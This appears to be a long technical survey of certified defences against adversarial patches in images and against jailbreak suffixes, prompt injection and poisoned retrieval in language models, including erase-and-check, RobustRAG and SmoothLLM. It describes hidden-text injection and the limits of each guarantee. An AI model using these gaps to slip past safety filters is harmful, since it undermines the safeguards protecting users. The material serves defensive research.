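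The length of inserted text can also matter on its own. When Zhang and colleagues varied the filler from 10 to 10,000 tokens, answers to individual questions tended to become less stable as the filler grew. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) reports that open models became less accurate on later problems when they had to solve several unrelated ones in a single context. A fixed token limit also allows a larger relative change to a short text than to a long one. Twenty tokens would double the length of a 20-token review but add only 0.2% to a 10,000-token document, whereas a patch of a given size always covers the same share of a fixed-size image.

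Text also has no clear counterpart to an imperceptible change in an image. Jia and Liang suggest that a paraphrase would be the closest equivalent to faint noise, but most edits to a sentence change its meaning at least slightly. A reader can also see every changed word, though they may not find the change suspicious.

An attacker can still hide text from people by exploiting how software displays it. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) gives the example of white text on a white background. *The Devil is in the Context* treats visibility as relative to a particular view, since a comment in a web page's code doesn't appear on the page but is readable in the source. Noise added to an image must be faint to stay invisible, whereas hidden text reaches the model unaltered and can be as long as the model's input allows.

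## Certifying a model by masking pixels or erasing tokens

A proof that covers a whole perturbation set can show that a model will withstand better attacks than those already known, which testing against known attacks can't show. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which such a proof guarantees the correct answer.

One way to prove that a model resists a patch or trigger is to mask or erase each place where it could be, one at a time. At least one attempt will remove the attack, but it is hard to know which result to believe.

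### PatchCleanser

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) hides parts of the image behind blank squares called masks. The defender assumes a maximum patch size and chooses the masks so that any patch of that size, wherever it lies, fits entirely under at least one of them. In an image 224 pixels wide and high, a patch of 32 by 32 pixels covers about 2% of the picture and has more than 37,000 possible positions. If each mask is 64 pixels wide and high and starts no more than 33 pixels after the previous one, six mask positions in each direction, 36 in all, are enough. Using so few masks requires large ones, each with four times the area of the patch.

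The defence runs an ordinary classifier on masked copies of the image:

1. Apply each of the 36 masks separately. If all the copies get the same label, return it.
2. Otherwise, find the most common label and take each copy that got a different one. Keep that copy's mask in place and add each of the 36 masks in turn as a second mask. If the label never changes, return it.
3. If no copy passes this test, return the most common label from step 1.

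Suppose a patch makes the classifier label a dog as a cat. Most of the masked copies get "cat", but the copy whose mask covers the patch gets "dog". Adding a second mask to that copy only hides a little more of a clean picture, so the label should stay "dog". Another copy that still shows the patch might get "fox". One of the second masks will cover the patch and change the label to "dog", so "fox" fails the test.

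The defender certifies a clean test image with a known label by checking that the classifier labels it correctly under each mask alone and under every pair of masks. With 36 masks there are 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 pairs, so this takes 666 predictions. If all of them are correct, no patch of the assumed size can make the defence mislabel the image.

To prove this, let m be a mask that covers the attacker's patch. Any copy with m in place is identical to a masked copy of the clean image, so the classifier labels it correctly, with or without another mask. A wrong answer would have to come from one of the three steps:

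- Step 1 returns a wrong label only if all 36 copies get it, but the copy under m gets the right one.
- Step 2 returns a wrong label only if that label survives every second mask. One of those masks is m, which brings back the right label.
- Step 3 returns a wrong label only if that label is the most common and no copy passed step 2. But step 2 would then have tested the copy under m, and that copy would have passed.

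The proof doesn't depend on how the attacker made the patch, so it covers universal patches, patches tailored to one image, and adaptive attacks by someone who fully understands the defence. It does require the image's correct label, so certified accuracy estimates how well the defence will work on similar images but doesn't guarantee a correct answer for any particular new photograph.

With a vision transformer as the classifier, PatchCleanser reached 83.9% accuracy on clean ImageNet images, less than one point below the same model without a defence. Its certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the image was 62.1%, while the best earlier method in the comparison reached 26.0%. Certified accuracy depends heavily on which patches the defender assumes are possible. The last two rows of the table come from a sample of 500 images.

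| Patches the attacker may use | Certified accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| One square, 1% of the image | 66.4% |
| One square, 2% | 62.1% |
| One square, 3% | 59.0% |
| One square, 25% | 20.5% |
| One rectangle of any shape, up to 1% | 49.8% |
| Two squares, 1% each | 45.8% |

The guarantee holds only if the defender doesn't underestimate the patch size, but overestimating it means fewer images can be certified. If the defender uses fewer masks, each one has to be larger and hides more of the picture. In one test, 36 masks took about 0.67 seconds per image and certified 62.2% of images, while a faster setting took 0.08 seconds and certified 44.3%. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the method to images that have several correct labels.

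### CertMask and MRCert

Most of the 666 predictions come from pairs of masks. In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried to eliminate the second round of masking. Their masks overlap more, so that k different masks cover each possible patch, with k = 6 in the main tests. When the predictions on the masked copies disagree, CertMask returns the label that appears exactly k times, or the most common label if there is no such label. Lyu and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet with a 2% patch, 13.4 points above PatchCleanser.

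The two figures probably aren't comparable. CertMask's four theorems concern how many masks cover each patch and how many masks are needed to achieve that coverage. None of them proves that the rule for choosing a label works. Suppose the six copies whose masks cover the patch are labeled "dog", and the attacker gets all the others labeled "cat". "Dog" appears exactly six times, so CertMask returns it. A proof would have to rule out the case where the attacker leaves one more copy labeled "dog", because then "dog" appears seven times, no label appears exactly six times, and CertMask returns "cat".

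CertMask's saving in computation is also doubtful at this setting. CertMask needs one prediction per mask, while the number of predictions PatchCleanser needs grows with the square of its number of masks. But CertMask's masks are only 48 pixels wide, and by the paper's formula it takes 42 × 28 = 1,176 of them to cover every 32-pixel patch six times.

A deployed defence may also have to certify a photograph that already contains a patch, without knowing the correct label. It could compare the model's answers for the masked copies with its answer for the unmasked photograph instead. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that this can't work when a patch has fooled the model on an image that was certifiable before the attack, because the mask that covers the patch restores the correct label, which disagrees with the answer for the unmasked photograph.

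MRCert solves this with up to four masks. If one or two masks can change an image's label, MRCert searches for a single mask under which adding any two more leaves the label unchanged, and returns that label. It certifies the answer if some single mask gives a label that no three further masks can change. The certificate then covers every image that differs from the input by one patch. These include the original photograph, so the attacked photograph must get the same label as the original. That label can still be wrong if the model was wrong about the original.

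Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet images with patches 16 pixels wide. Among the attacked images that fooled the ordinary model, MRCert certified the correct label for 35.1%, while PatchCURE, a more efficient successor to PatchCleanser, certified none. MRCert certified slightly fewer clean images than PatchCURE, 57.8% against 63.5%, because the label has to stay the same under three masks instead of two. For 38.7% of clean images, MRCert could guarantee a certificate for both the image and every patched version of it. With 32-pixel patches, this fell to 15.6%.

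### Raising an alarm instead of recovering the label

The proof is much simpler if the defender only needs to detect a patch, not recover the right label. Certified detection runs the model on the whole image and on each masked copy, and raises an alarm if any copy gets a different label. If the model labels a clean image correctly under each of the 36 masks, any patch that causes a wrong answer must set off the alarm, because the mask that covers the patch restores the right label. Certification takes only 36 predictions, each with one mask instead of two.

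Xiang and colleagues compared PatchCleanser with an earlier detector called Minority Reports, using the same masks and the same type of classifier. Minority Reports certified up to 74.3% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 2% of the image, but the setting that achieved this lowered its accuracy on clean images. When they adjusted it to match PatchCleanser's clean accuracy of about 84%, both methods certified about 60% of images. An attacker can set off the detector's alarm deliberately, which could leave a driverless car unable to read a sign.

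Ordinary certified detection gives no guarantee for images that the model mislabels under some masks. The detector may raise an alarm on the clean version of such an image, but an attacker may be able to prevent the alarm with a patch that makes the model give every masked copy the same wrong label. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) address this in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* with HiCert, a detector that also raises an alarm when the model has low confidence in its label for any masked copy.

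HiCert certifies a clean image if the model has low confidence whenever it mislabels a masked copy of that image. If an attacker's patch makes the model mislabel the whole image, the patch still can't affect the copy whose mask covers it. The model either labels that copy correctly, which disagrees with its label for the whole image, or mislabels it with low confidence, and HiCert raises an alarm in both cases.

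With a 2% patch on ImageNet, HiCert's certified accuracy was only 0.1 points below its clean accuracy, while the gap for ViP, an earlier detector, was 9.1 points. But every image that HiCert can certify only because of its confidence rule sets off the alarm even without a patch, and HiCert guarantees only that an attacker can't turn that alarm off. The small gap therefore doesn't mean that a system can use nearly all of the images.

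### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, apply a similar idea to the suffixes that make chat models answer harmful requests. Their defence needs a filter, which is a separate model that labels a prompt as harmful or safe. It works as follows:

1. Choose d, the largest number of tokens the attacker might have inserted, and decide where they could be.
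2. Make every shorter version of the prompt that results from erasing up to d tokens in those places.
3. Run the filter on the full prompt and on every shorter version.
4. Flag the prompt as harmful if the filter labels any of them harmful.

The proof is very short. Let P be a harmful prompt to which the attacker has added at most d tokens. One of the shorter versions is then exactly P, so if the filter flags P by itself, the procedure flags the attacked prompt too. It follows that

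share of attacked harmful prompts flagged ≥ share of clean harmful prompts that the filter flags.

Nobody has to run an attack to measure this guarantee. It is enough to test the filter on ordinary harmful prompts.

The number of checks depends on where the attacker can insert tokens. For an input of 50 tokens, including any the attacker added, the counts are:

| What the attacker may have inserted | Versions to check | How the number arises |
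|---|---|---|
| A suffix of up to 20 tokens | 21 | The full input and 20 shorter versions |
| One block of up to 20 tokens, anywhere | 811 | 1 + (50 + 49 + … + 31) |
| Up to 3 tokens, scattered anywhere | 20,876 | 1 + 50 + 1,225 + 19,600 |

Allowing for 20 scattered tokens would take more than 100 trillion checks. With a filter based on DistilBERT, a small transformer, Kumar and colleagues found that checking a prompt took 0.3 seconds for up to two scattered tokens, 4.6 seconds for up to four and 28 seconds for up to six. For suffixes, they also tried checking only a random 30% of the versions with tokens erased. This still caught more than 90% of the attacks they tested, but without a guarantee.

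One filter used Llama 2 to judge whether each text was harmful, and it flagged 92% of 520 harmful requests. The DistilBERT filter, trained for the task, flagged all 120 harmful requests in its test set. The certified accuracies are therefore 92% and 100% for any value of d.

A larger d makes the filter wrongly flag more safe prompts, because it has more versions of each prompt to check and a single mistake is enough to flag the whole prompt. Suppose the filter wrongly flags each version of a safe prompt with an independent probability of 0.1%. The prompt would then pass 21 checks 98% of the time, 811 checks 44% of the time and 20,876 checks almost never. Real errors aren't independent, because the versions of one prompt resemble each other, so the measured results were better than these figures.

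With suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the Llama 2 filter passed 97% of safe prompts and the DistilBERT filter passed 98%. Llama 2's accuracy fell faster when Kumar and colleagues allowed for an inserted block anywhere in the prompt, and they stopped testing it at 12 tokens because it had become much less accurate and much slower. DistilBERT still passed 98.3% of safe prompts at 30 tokens.

However, these prompts were easy. ChatGPT wrote them on subjects such as solar energy and Marie Curie, and they averaged only about 14 tokens. A 14-token prompt contains just 105 blocks that the procedure could erase, no matter how large d is. That probably explains why DistilBERT's result was the same at 10, 20 and 30 tokens. A long document would need many more checks, and the filter could get any of them wrong.

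### Why the text certificate is higher

PatchCleanser's 62.1% and erase-and-check's 92% come from different tasks. PatchCleanser's classifier chooses among 1,000 labels and erase-and-check's chooses only between harmful and safe, so it is more useful to compare each certificate with the same model's accuracy on clean inputs. Erase-and-check's certificate equals its filter's clean accuracy on harmful prompts. PatchCleanser's certificate is almost 23 points below the 84.8% clean accuracy of its vision transformer without the defence.

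One reason is that erasing an insertion leaves the complete harmful prompt for the filter to recognise, while masking a patch leaves the image classifier with a picture that has parts missing. The mask is also larger than the patch, so it hides pixels that the attacker never touched.

The other reason is that erase-and-check guards against only one kind of error, harmful prompts passing as safe, so it can flag a prompt as soon as any version looks harmful. PatchCleanser has to stop an attacker from changing any label into any other. If a copy is labelled "dog", the attacker may have caused that label, so PatchCleanser needs the second round to check it.

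Certified detection raises an alarm without recovering the label, so it can be used to estimate the two effects separately. Minority Reports certified at most 74.3% of images. Hiding pixels accounts for roughly the drop from 84.8% to 74.3%, and recovering the label accounts for roughly the further drop to 62.1%. The split is approximate because the two defences had different clean accuracies at these settings.

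Neither advantage comes from tokens being discrete. Cropping off the adversarial frame of Żołna and colleagues would restore the original image exactly, because the frame overwrites nothing. But if an attacker replaces a word, erasing the new word doesn't bring back the old one. A certificate for replaced words would have to depend on how well the filter handles prompts with gaps, much as PatchCleanser's certificate depends on how well the classifier handles masked images.

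The one-sided guarantee suits this task, but it wouldn't suit a classifier of film reviews, for example. A rule that called a review negative whenever any shortened version looked negative would stop an attacker from making a bad review look good, but anyone could still make a good review look bad by adding "terrible".

The certificate does not cover attacks that get safe prompts refused. Kumar and colleagues argue that such attacks make little sense for chat models, because users have no reason to attack their own prompts this way. That is reasonable when the user writes the whole prompt, but if it includes a web page written by someone else, one harmful sentence on the page could be enough to block the user's request. Certified detection for images has the same weakness, since an attacker can trigger an alert at will.

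### What the text certificate doesn't cover

Erase-and-check protects only against insertions up to the length, and in the places, that the defender chose. If the defender allows for 20 tokens, the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who adds 21. Erasing only suffixes gives no guarantee against a string in the middle, and erasing a single block gives none against two separate blocks. Kumar and colleagues show how to extend the method to several blocks, but the number of checks grows very quickly.

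The guarantee doesn't cover rewording, because if an attacker replaces the words of a harmful request, erasing tokens can't restore the original. The filter may still recognise the new wording.

The procedure also guarantees nothing for a harmful prompt that the filter misses when it is clean. Llama 2, used as the filter, missed 8% of the test prompts, but an attacker can try other requests until one gets past it. The attacker then doesn't need a suffix to fool the filter, but must still overcome the chat model's own safety training. Certified accuracy on a standard set of prompts is therefore a less reliable guide here than it is for road signs, whose content the attacker usually doesn't choose.

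The 100% for DistilBERT is also uncertain. The filter missed none of the 120 test prompts, but its true miss rate on similar prompts could still be about 2.5%. The test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, so the filter could do worse on other kinds of harmful request.

### Training on masked images and erased prompts

PatchCleanser's certificate depends on the classifier's accuracy on masked images, and training on such images can raise that accuracy directly. Xiang and colleagues used a simple version of this training, covering two random squares in each image. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) improved on their results for ordinary photographs with a different form of masked training.

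The effect can be much larger when the important details are small. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied PatchCleanser to German road signs, with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. A small convolutional network trained normally misclassified about 3% of images when a mask was near the border, but 50% to 59% with each of the four masks over the centre. A central mask can hide the digits that distinguish a limit of 30 from one of 80. Certification requires all 666 predictions to be right, so because of these few masks the defence certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test.

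Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on images covered by random pairs of the defence's masks, choosing central masks more often. They left the defence unchanged, so the proof still holds. The table gives results for 2,000 test images.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy with the defence | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under actual patches, with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, normal | 93.8% | 1.7% | 72.8% |
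| Small network, masked | 93.2% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50, normal | 96.1% | 4.8% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50, masked | 93.7% | 60.0% | 85.7% |

PatchCleanser slightly lowered the accuracy of normally trained networks against the patches in this test. Without the defence, the networks had accuracies of 76.1% and 76.6% under attack. The patches targeted the undefended networks, so an attacker who took PatchCleanser into account could probably lower accuracy further.

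The new method improves certified accuracy, but the improvement would probably be smaller if it were compared with PatchCleanser as Xiang and colleagues usually trained it, with random masks. Saxena and colleagues compare it with a version trained without them, which they call the original PatchCleanser. Training also can't help when a mask hides everything that distinguishes two signs.

Kumar and colleagues trained their DistilBERT filter on shortened prompts to reduce false alarms. They added erased versions of safe prompts to the training data and labelled them safe, but left out erased versions of harmful prompts, which may no longer be harmful. This training can't raise the certificate directly, because the certificate depends only on complete harmful prompts. It may be why DistilBERT coped better than Llama 2 as the number of checks grew, but the two filters differ in other ways, so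 the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

Such training has a limit, because erasing words can turn a safe prompt into a harmful one. For example, erasing a block of five words from "How do I teach my son not to steal a car?" leaves "How do I steal a car?" If the filter flags the shorter question, erase-and-check flags the innocent one too. If training teaches the filter to let the shorter question pass, it will also miss that question when someone asks it directly, which weakens the certificate. A better filter can't solve this problem, because the innocent question is the harmful one with five words inserted, and any defence that guarantees to flag the harmful question after every such insertion must flag both.

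## Certifying a model by splitting the input and voting

A defender who doesn't know where an attack is can also run the model on separate parts of the input and take a vote among the results. An attack confined to one place can change only the votes that depend on that place. Suppose it can change at most Δ votes. Moving one vote from the winning label to its closest rival reduces the lead by two, so the attack can reduce the lead by at most 2Δ. A label that leads by more than 2Δ on the clean input will therefore still win, whatever the attack contains.

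Voting runs the model on only a small part of the input at a time, whereas masking leaves most of the input visible. Voting therefore works only if the model can often find the right answer from a fragment.

### Counting the bands a patch can touch

*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides images into overlapping vertical bands. One band starts at every column, and bands that reach the right edge continue from the left, so an image w pixels wide has w bands. A classifier labels each band with the rest of the image blanked out, and the model outputs the most common label.

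If a patch covers columns i to i + m − 1, a band of width s overlaps it when the band starts anywhere from column i − s + 1 to column i + m − 1. That is m + s − 1 starting positions, so the winning label needs a lead of

2 × (m + s − 1) votes,

or one more if a tie would go to the rival. The table shows what this means for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. Both patches cover about 2% of the image.

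| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Patch size in pixels | 5 × 5 | 42 × 42 |
| Band width in pixels | 4 | 25 |
| Bands the patch can touch | 8 of 32 | 66 of 299 |
| Lead needed | 16 votes | 132 votes |
| Clean accuracy | 83.8% | 44.6% |
| Certified accuracy | 57.6% | 13.9% |

An earlier method classified images from randomly scattered pixels, which are more likely than a block of adjacent pixels to include part of a patch. In an image of 8 by 8 pixels with a 3-by-3 patch, four random pixels include part of the patch 46% of the time, compared with 25% for a random block of four adjacent pixels. Scattered pixels can also be chosen in so many ways that the defender has to estimate the vote from a random sample. With bands, the defender can count every vote, which makes the guarantee exact. On CIFAR-10, counting every vote took 32 runs of the classifier per image instead of at least 10,000,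 and it raised certified accuracy by about 7 percentage points over sampling the bands.

The guarantee holds only if the attack is confined to one region. A universal perturbation changes every band, so it can corrupt every vote. Levine and Feizi tested their CIFAR-10 model against faint noise that covered the whole image but was not universal, and found it somewhat less accurate than an undefended model. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) adds that real interference, for example in medical images, may be irregular or appear in several regions.

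### Limiting what each feature depends on

A convolutional network already computes many local features and combines them into one answer. Each feature depends on an area of the image called its receptive field. In ResNet-50 this area is 483 pixels wide, wider than the whole image, so even a small patch can affect most features. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) measured the effect with patches covering 3% of ImageNet pictures. The share of local features pointing to a wrong label rose from 60% to 84%, and the network's final answer was wrong 99.9% of the time.

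PatchGuard uses a network with receptive fields only 17 pixels wide. If the patch is p pixels wide, the receptive field r pixels wide and neighbouring features s pixels apart, the patch can corrupt a square of features with a side of at most

(p + r − 1) / s, rounded up.

If each feature has a 17-pixel receptive field and features are spaced 8 pixels apart, a 32-pixel patch can corrupt at most (32 + 17 − 1)/8 = 6 features along each axis. That is at most 36 features in total, out of roughly 680 in an image 224 pixels wide.

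Simple averaging would still be unsafe because the evidence a feature gives for a label has no upper limit, so a few enormous values can outweigh all the others. PatchGuard therefore sets negative evidence to zero. For each label, it then removes the square window of features with the most evidence and adds up the rest. It predicts the label with the highest total.

An attacker therefore gains little by promoting a wrong label. Let t be the evidence for that label outside the corrupted square and e the evidence inside it. If PatchGuard removes the corrupted square, t remains. If it removes a different square, that square must hold at least e, so at most t remains. The attacker can also erase all evidence for the right label inside the corrupted square, and PatchGuard will then remove a second square of genuine evidence. An image is certifiable if the right label still wins after losing both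 squares, wherever the patch is.

Against a 2% patch on ImageNet, PatchGuard certified 26.0% of images, with a clean accuracy of 54.6%. Its small-field network and its removal rule both seem to matter. The same rule applied to Levine and Feizi's bands certified only 15.7%, and an earlier defence with a similar network but a different way of limiting extreme values certified 7.1%.

### Faster and more accurate voting with transformers

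Voting became much more practical with vision transformers. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) kept Levine and Feizi's voting rule but used a vision transformer as the classifier. A convolutional network has to process the blanked-out part of the picture, but a transformer can drop the blank tokens. Its attention layers can also connect distant parts of a band directly.

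The table shows results on ImageNet with bands 19 pixels wide and a 2% patch. The first two classifiers are similar in size, as are the next two.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time for 1,024 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 51.5% | 18.3% | 149.5 s |
| ViT-S | 63.5% | 31.6% | 14.0 s |
| Wide ResNet-101-2 | 61.4% | 28.1% | 694.5 s |
| ViT-B | 69.3% | 38.3% | 31.5 s |
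| ViT-B, using every tenth band | 68.3% | 36.9% | 3.2 s |

An undefended ResNet-50 took 0.67 seconds and had a clean accuracy of 76.1%. Widening the bands to 37 pixels raised ViT-B's clean accuracy to 73.2% and left its certified accuracy almost unchanged at 38.2%. A patch touches more bands when they are wider, but each band's vote is more often right.

Voting still trails masking on ordinary images. In tests by Zhou and colleagues with 32-pixel patches, a recent voting defence had a clean accuracy of 71.4% and certified 41.2% of images, compared with 81.4% and 53.4% for the masking defence PatchCURE. But voting can certify a photograph that may already contain a patch, which PatchCURE can't do if the patch has fooled the model. If the winning label leads by more than 2Δ on the received photograph, the unattacked original must get the same label. A clean image needs a lead of more than 4Δ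 to be sure of keeping a 2Δ lead after an attack, and the voting defence could guarantee certificates for both the clean image and all its patched versions in only 12.1% of cases.

### Answering from one passage at a time

Language models often answer questions using passages retrieved by a search system, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Normally the model reads all the passages together, so one malicious web page can affect the whole answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposed RobustRAG, which gives the model one passage or small group of passages at a time and then combines the answers.

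Multiple-choice questions need only a majority vote. Suppose the system retrieves ten passages and the attacker controls one. Among the nine clean passages, five support answer A, three support B and one supports C. The attacker can raise B to four votes, but A still wins. In general, A is safe if it leads by more than k′ votes among the clean passages, where k′ is the number of malicious ones. The threshold is k′ rather than 2k′ because this count already excludes the clean passages that the malicious ones displaced.

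Free-form answers are harder to count, since "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" mean the same thing. RobustRAG's first solution extracts keywords from each answer and counts each keyword once per answer. It keeps the common ones and asks the model to answer again using only those keywords, without the passages. In the tests on short answers, a keyword had to appear in at least two answers if all ten passages produced an answer. One malicious passage therefore couldn't introduce the keyword "Fuji" by itself, but it could supply the second vote for a keyword from one clean passage. To certify a question, the defender has to try every combination of such borderline keywords and check that the final answer is always right.

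The second solution combines the answers while the model writes them. At each step, the model computes the probability of every possible next token separately for each passage, and RobustRAG adds these probabilities up. If the top token leads the next one by more than a threshold η, RobustRAG uses it. Otherwise, it uses the token the model would choose without any passages.

Let A and B be the two highest sums over the clean passages. Each malicious passage can add between 0 and 1 to any token's sum, so the attacker does best by adding nothing to the leader and k′ to its rival. The lead is then A − B − k′, which is still greater than η if

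A − B > η + k′.

Suppose that one passage is malicious and η is 4. The clean passages can then lead to three outcomes:

- With a lead above 5, RobustRAG always uses the leading token.
- With a lead above 3 and up to 5, the attacker can decide whether it uses the leading token or the one chosen without passages.
- With a lead of 3 or less, it always uses the token chosen without passages.

The attacker can't insert a token of their own in any of these cases. With η at 0, the leading token is safe if its lead is above 1. Below that, the attacker may be able to choose the token, so certification fails. A higher threshold η therefore gives more protection, but the model writes more of the answer without the passages. When Mistral-7B wrote short biographies, raising η from 1 to 4 increased the certified quality score from about 46 to 51 out of 100 but lowered the score without an attack from 71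 to 63.

Each token depends on the ones before it, so certification has to follow both branches whenever the attacker can choose between two tokens. The guaranteed quality is that of the worst answer any branch can produce.

### What RobustRAG could certify

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on two models of about 7 billion parameters, Mistral-7B and Llama 2, with one malicious passage in ten. RealtimeQA has questions about recent news, and Natural Questions has questions people typed into a search engine. The ranges cover both models and, for short answers, both ways of combining the answers.

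| Task | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 78–81% | 69–71% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | 61–71% | 31–38% |
| Natural Questions, short answers | 53–62% | 26–36% |

Each row covers only 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. The gap between the first two rows is large enough to matter, and both use questions from the same source, so much of the lost certification probably comes from having to combine free-form text.

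The guarantee covers any text in the malicious passage, whether it contains false facts, gibberish or an injected command. In tests on RealtimeQA short answers, one passage with an injected command cut Llama 2's accuracy to 1% and Mistral's to 5%. With RobustRAG, accuracy under the same attack was between 57% and 72%. These accuracies are far above the certified ones, but a stronger attack could lower them.

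Certified accuracy falls as the number of malicious passages rises, and it reaches zero when they make up five of the ten. The practical limit is often lower, because many retrieved passages don't answer the question. If only three of ten passages are useful, three malicious ones can match them. Xiang and colleagues argue that in that situation even a person couldn't answer reliably from the passages alone.

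The defender can also put several passages in each group. With groups of three, one version of RobustRAG recovered the 7 points of ordinary accuracy it had lost on RealtimeQA with Mistral. But ten passages then make only four groups, so one malicious passage corrupts a quarter of the votes. RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG. It runs the model many times, but each run processes much less text.

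Xiang also led the work on PatchGuard, which the RobustRAG paper cites as earlier certification work for classifiers. PatchGuard limits how much of the image each feature depends on, and RobustRAG similarly limits how many passages each answer depends on. Both then combine the results so that extreme values have limited influence. Text has an advantage here because a malicious passage belongs to only one group, while a patch can touch many overlapping bands or receptive fields.

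### Newer ways to combine passages

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid generating many answers by comparing the passages before the model reads them. The method forms every subset of a given size and represents each one as a point in embedding space. It then finds the smallest ball, centred on one of these points, that contains more than half of the points. The model receives a weighted average of the embeddings from the subset at the centre.

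This works only if most subsets contain no poisoned passages, which is stricter than requiring most passages to be clean. If two of ten passages are poisoned, 28 of the 45 possible pairs are clean. If three are poisoned, only 21 pairs are clean, so the condition fails even though seven of the ten passages are clean.

Tan and colleagues report 71% accuracy and a 1% attack success rate on a set of search questions with 20% of the passages poisoned. They measured these figures against particular attacks. They prove a limit on how far poisoned passages can move the averaged embedding, but a small move could still change the answer, so their guarantee is weaker than RobustRAG's. They designed the method for passages with false content, not for prompt injection.

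*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, ReliabilityRAG, which uses a graph method to look for a consistent majority of passages and also considers how reliable each source is. This could help when a few good sources compete with many bad ones, as long as the attacker can't fake the signs of reliability. Xiang and colleagues chose not to rely on search rankings or dates because attackers can manipulate both.

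Voting can also protect against triggers planted during training. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and has the models vote on every token. Each poisoned example can then corrupt only one model. The winning token must lead by at least 2k + 1 votes to guarantee that k poisoned examples can't change the result.

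Ghitu and Wicker also calculate how many examples an attacker would need to force one particular token, which is often more than the number needed just to change the result. Suppose ten models cast six votes for A, three for B and one for C. Moving two votes from A to B changes the result, but making D the clear winner requires moving four. In tests with planted triggers, the method reduced attack success from 40–48% to below 6%. Running so many models for every token is slow, which Ghitu and Wicker describe as an open problem.

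### Splitting a single text

Retrieved passages come with boundaries that the attacker can't move, but a single text doesn't, and its variable length makes them hard to impose. If a defender cuts a document into blocks of 50 tokens, replacing one token changes only one block, just as a patch changes only the bands of an image that it covers. But inserting a token at the beginning shifts every later token by one position, which changes every block.

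One alternative is to choose the parts at random. In random masking, the defender hides most of the words, classifies what remains and repeats this many times. The calculation is the one that Levine and Feizi give for scattered pixels. If the text has n words, the defender keeps m of them and the attacker has replaced k, the probability that a sample contains at least one replaced word is

Δ = 1 − C(n − k, m) / C(n, m),

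where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. With 100 words, 10 kept and 3 replaced, Δ is about 27%. A label that wins more than 77% of all possible samples of the clean text will therefore keep its majority. Since the defender can't test every sample, the guarantee holds with high probability and not with certainty. It also assumes that the attack leaves the number of words unchanged, so it covers replacements but not insertions.

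Random deletion can handle insertions. The defender removes each token independently with probability p, classifies the rest and takes a vote over many samples. If an attacker inserts k tokens, all of them disappear from a sample with probability pᵏ, and what remains is an ordinary random sample of the original text. If the classifier gives the right label on a share q of samples from the clean text, its share after the attack is therefore at least

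pᵏ × q.

The right label keeps its majority if this is more than one half. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.98, the guarantee covers up to six inserted tokens, but the classifier has to work from about a tenth of the text. Similar reasoning covers deleted and replaced tokens, which gives a guarantee for any attack within a certain edit distance. Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another.

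This method cannot handle long suffixes. A majority vote covers 20 inserted tokens only if p is above 0.966. At that level, a 14-token request with a 20-token suffix would be cut to about one token on average, which is too little for any filter to judge the request. Kumar and colleagues note that many earlier certificates for text assume small changes such as synonyms, while a suffix can be longer than the request itself.

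Kumar and colleagues compared erase-and-check with randomised smoothing, the general method of voting over random versions of an input, and report that erase-and-check gave significantly better guarantees. They attribute this to the task being one-sided. Erase-and-check needs only one version without the suffix, while a majority vote needs the suffix to be missing or harmless in most versions.

SmoothLLM, a 2023 defence for chat models, also uses random changes. It makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and complies or refuses according to the majority of the model's replies. Its guarantee relies on a different kind of assumption, that an adversarial suffix stops working once a certain number of its characters have changed. If the changes disable the suffix in 80% of copies, a majority of nine copies will be safe about 98% of the time.

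The other guarantees in this section assume a limit on how much of the input the attacker controls. SmoothLLM's guarantee also assumes that random changes to the text will stop the attack from working, and an attacker may be able to get around this by searching for a suffix that survives such changes. The assumption is plausible for gibberish suffixes such as those Liu and colleagues used against Jev, which mostly stopped working when the wording changed. It is much less plausible for a persuasive request in plain English, which a model can still understand with several typing errors.

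### Questions that need the whole input

Voting works on photographs because many separate parts of a photograph can each be enough to identify its subject. A narrow band through a dog, for example, may show fur, an ear or a leg. A sentence often has no such parts. "I expected to hate this film, but I was wrong" is positive, yet the first half suggests a negative review and the second half doesn't mention the film. An argument has the same problem, because its conclusion may follow from two premises together but from neither alone.

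Splitting can also fail when each passage makes sense by itself. Suppose someone asks which country a film's director was born in. One passage names the director and another gives the director's birthplace. A model that reads them separately can't answer from either, so RobustRAG has no correct votes to count. Testing every pair of passages wouldn't solve this. Ten passages make 45 pairs. If only one pair contains both facts, the right answer gets one vote, while a malicious passage appears in nine pairs.

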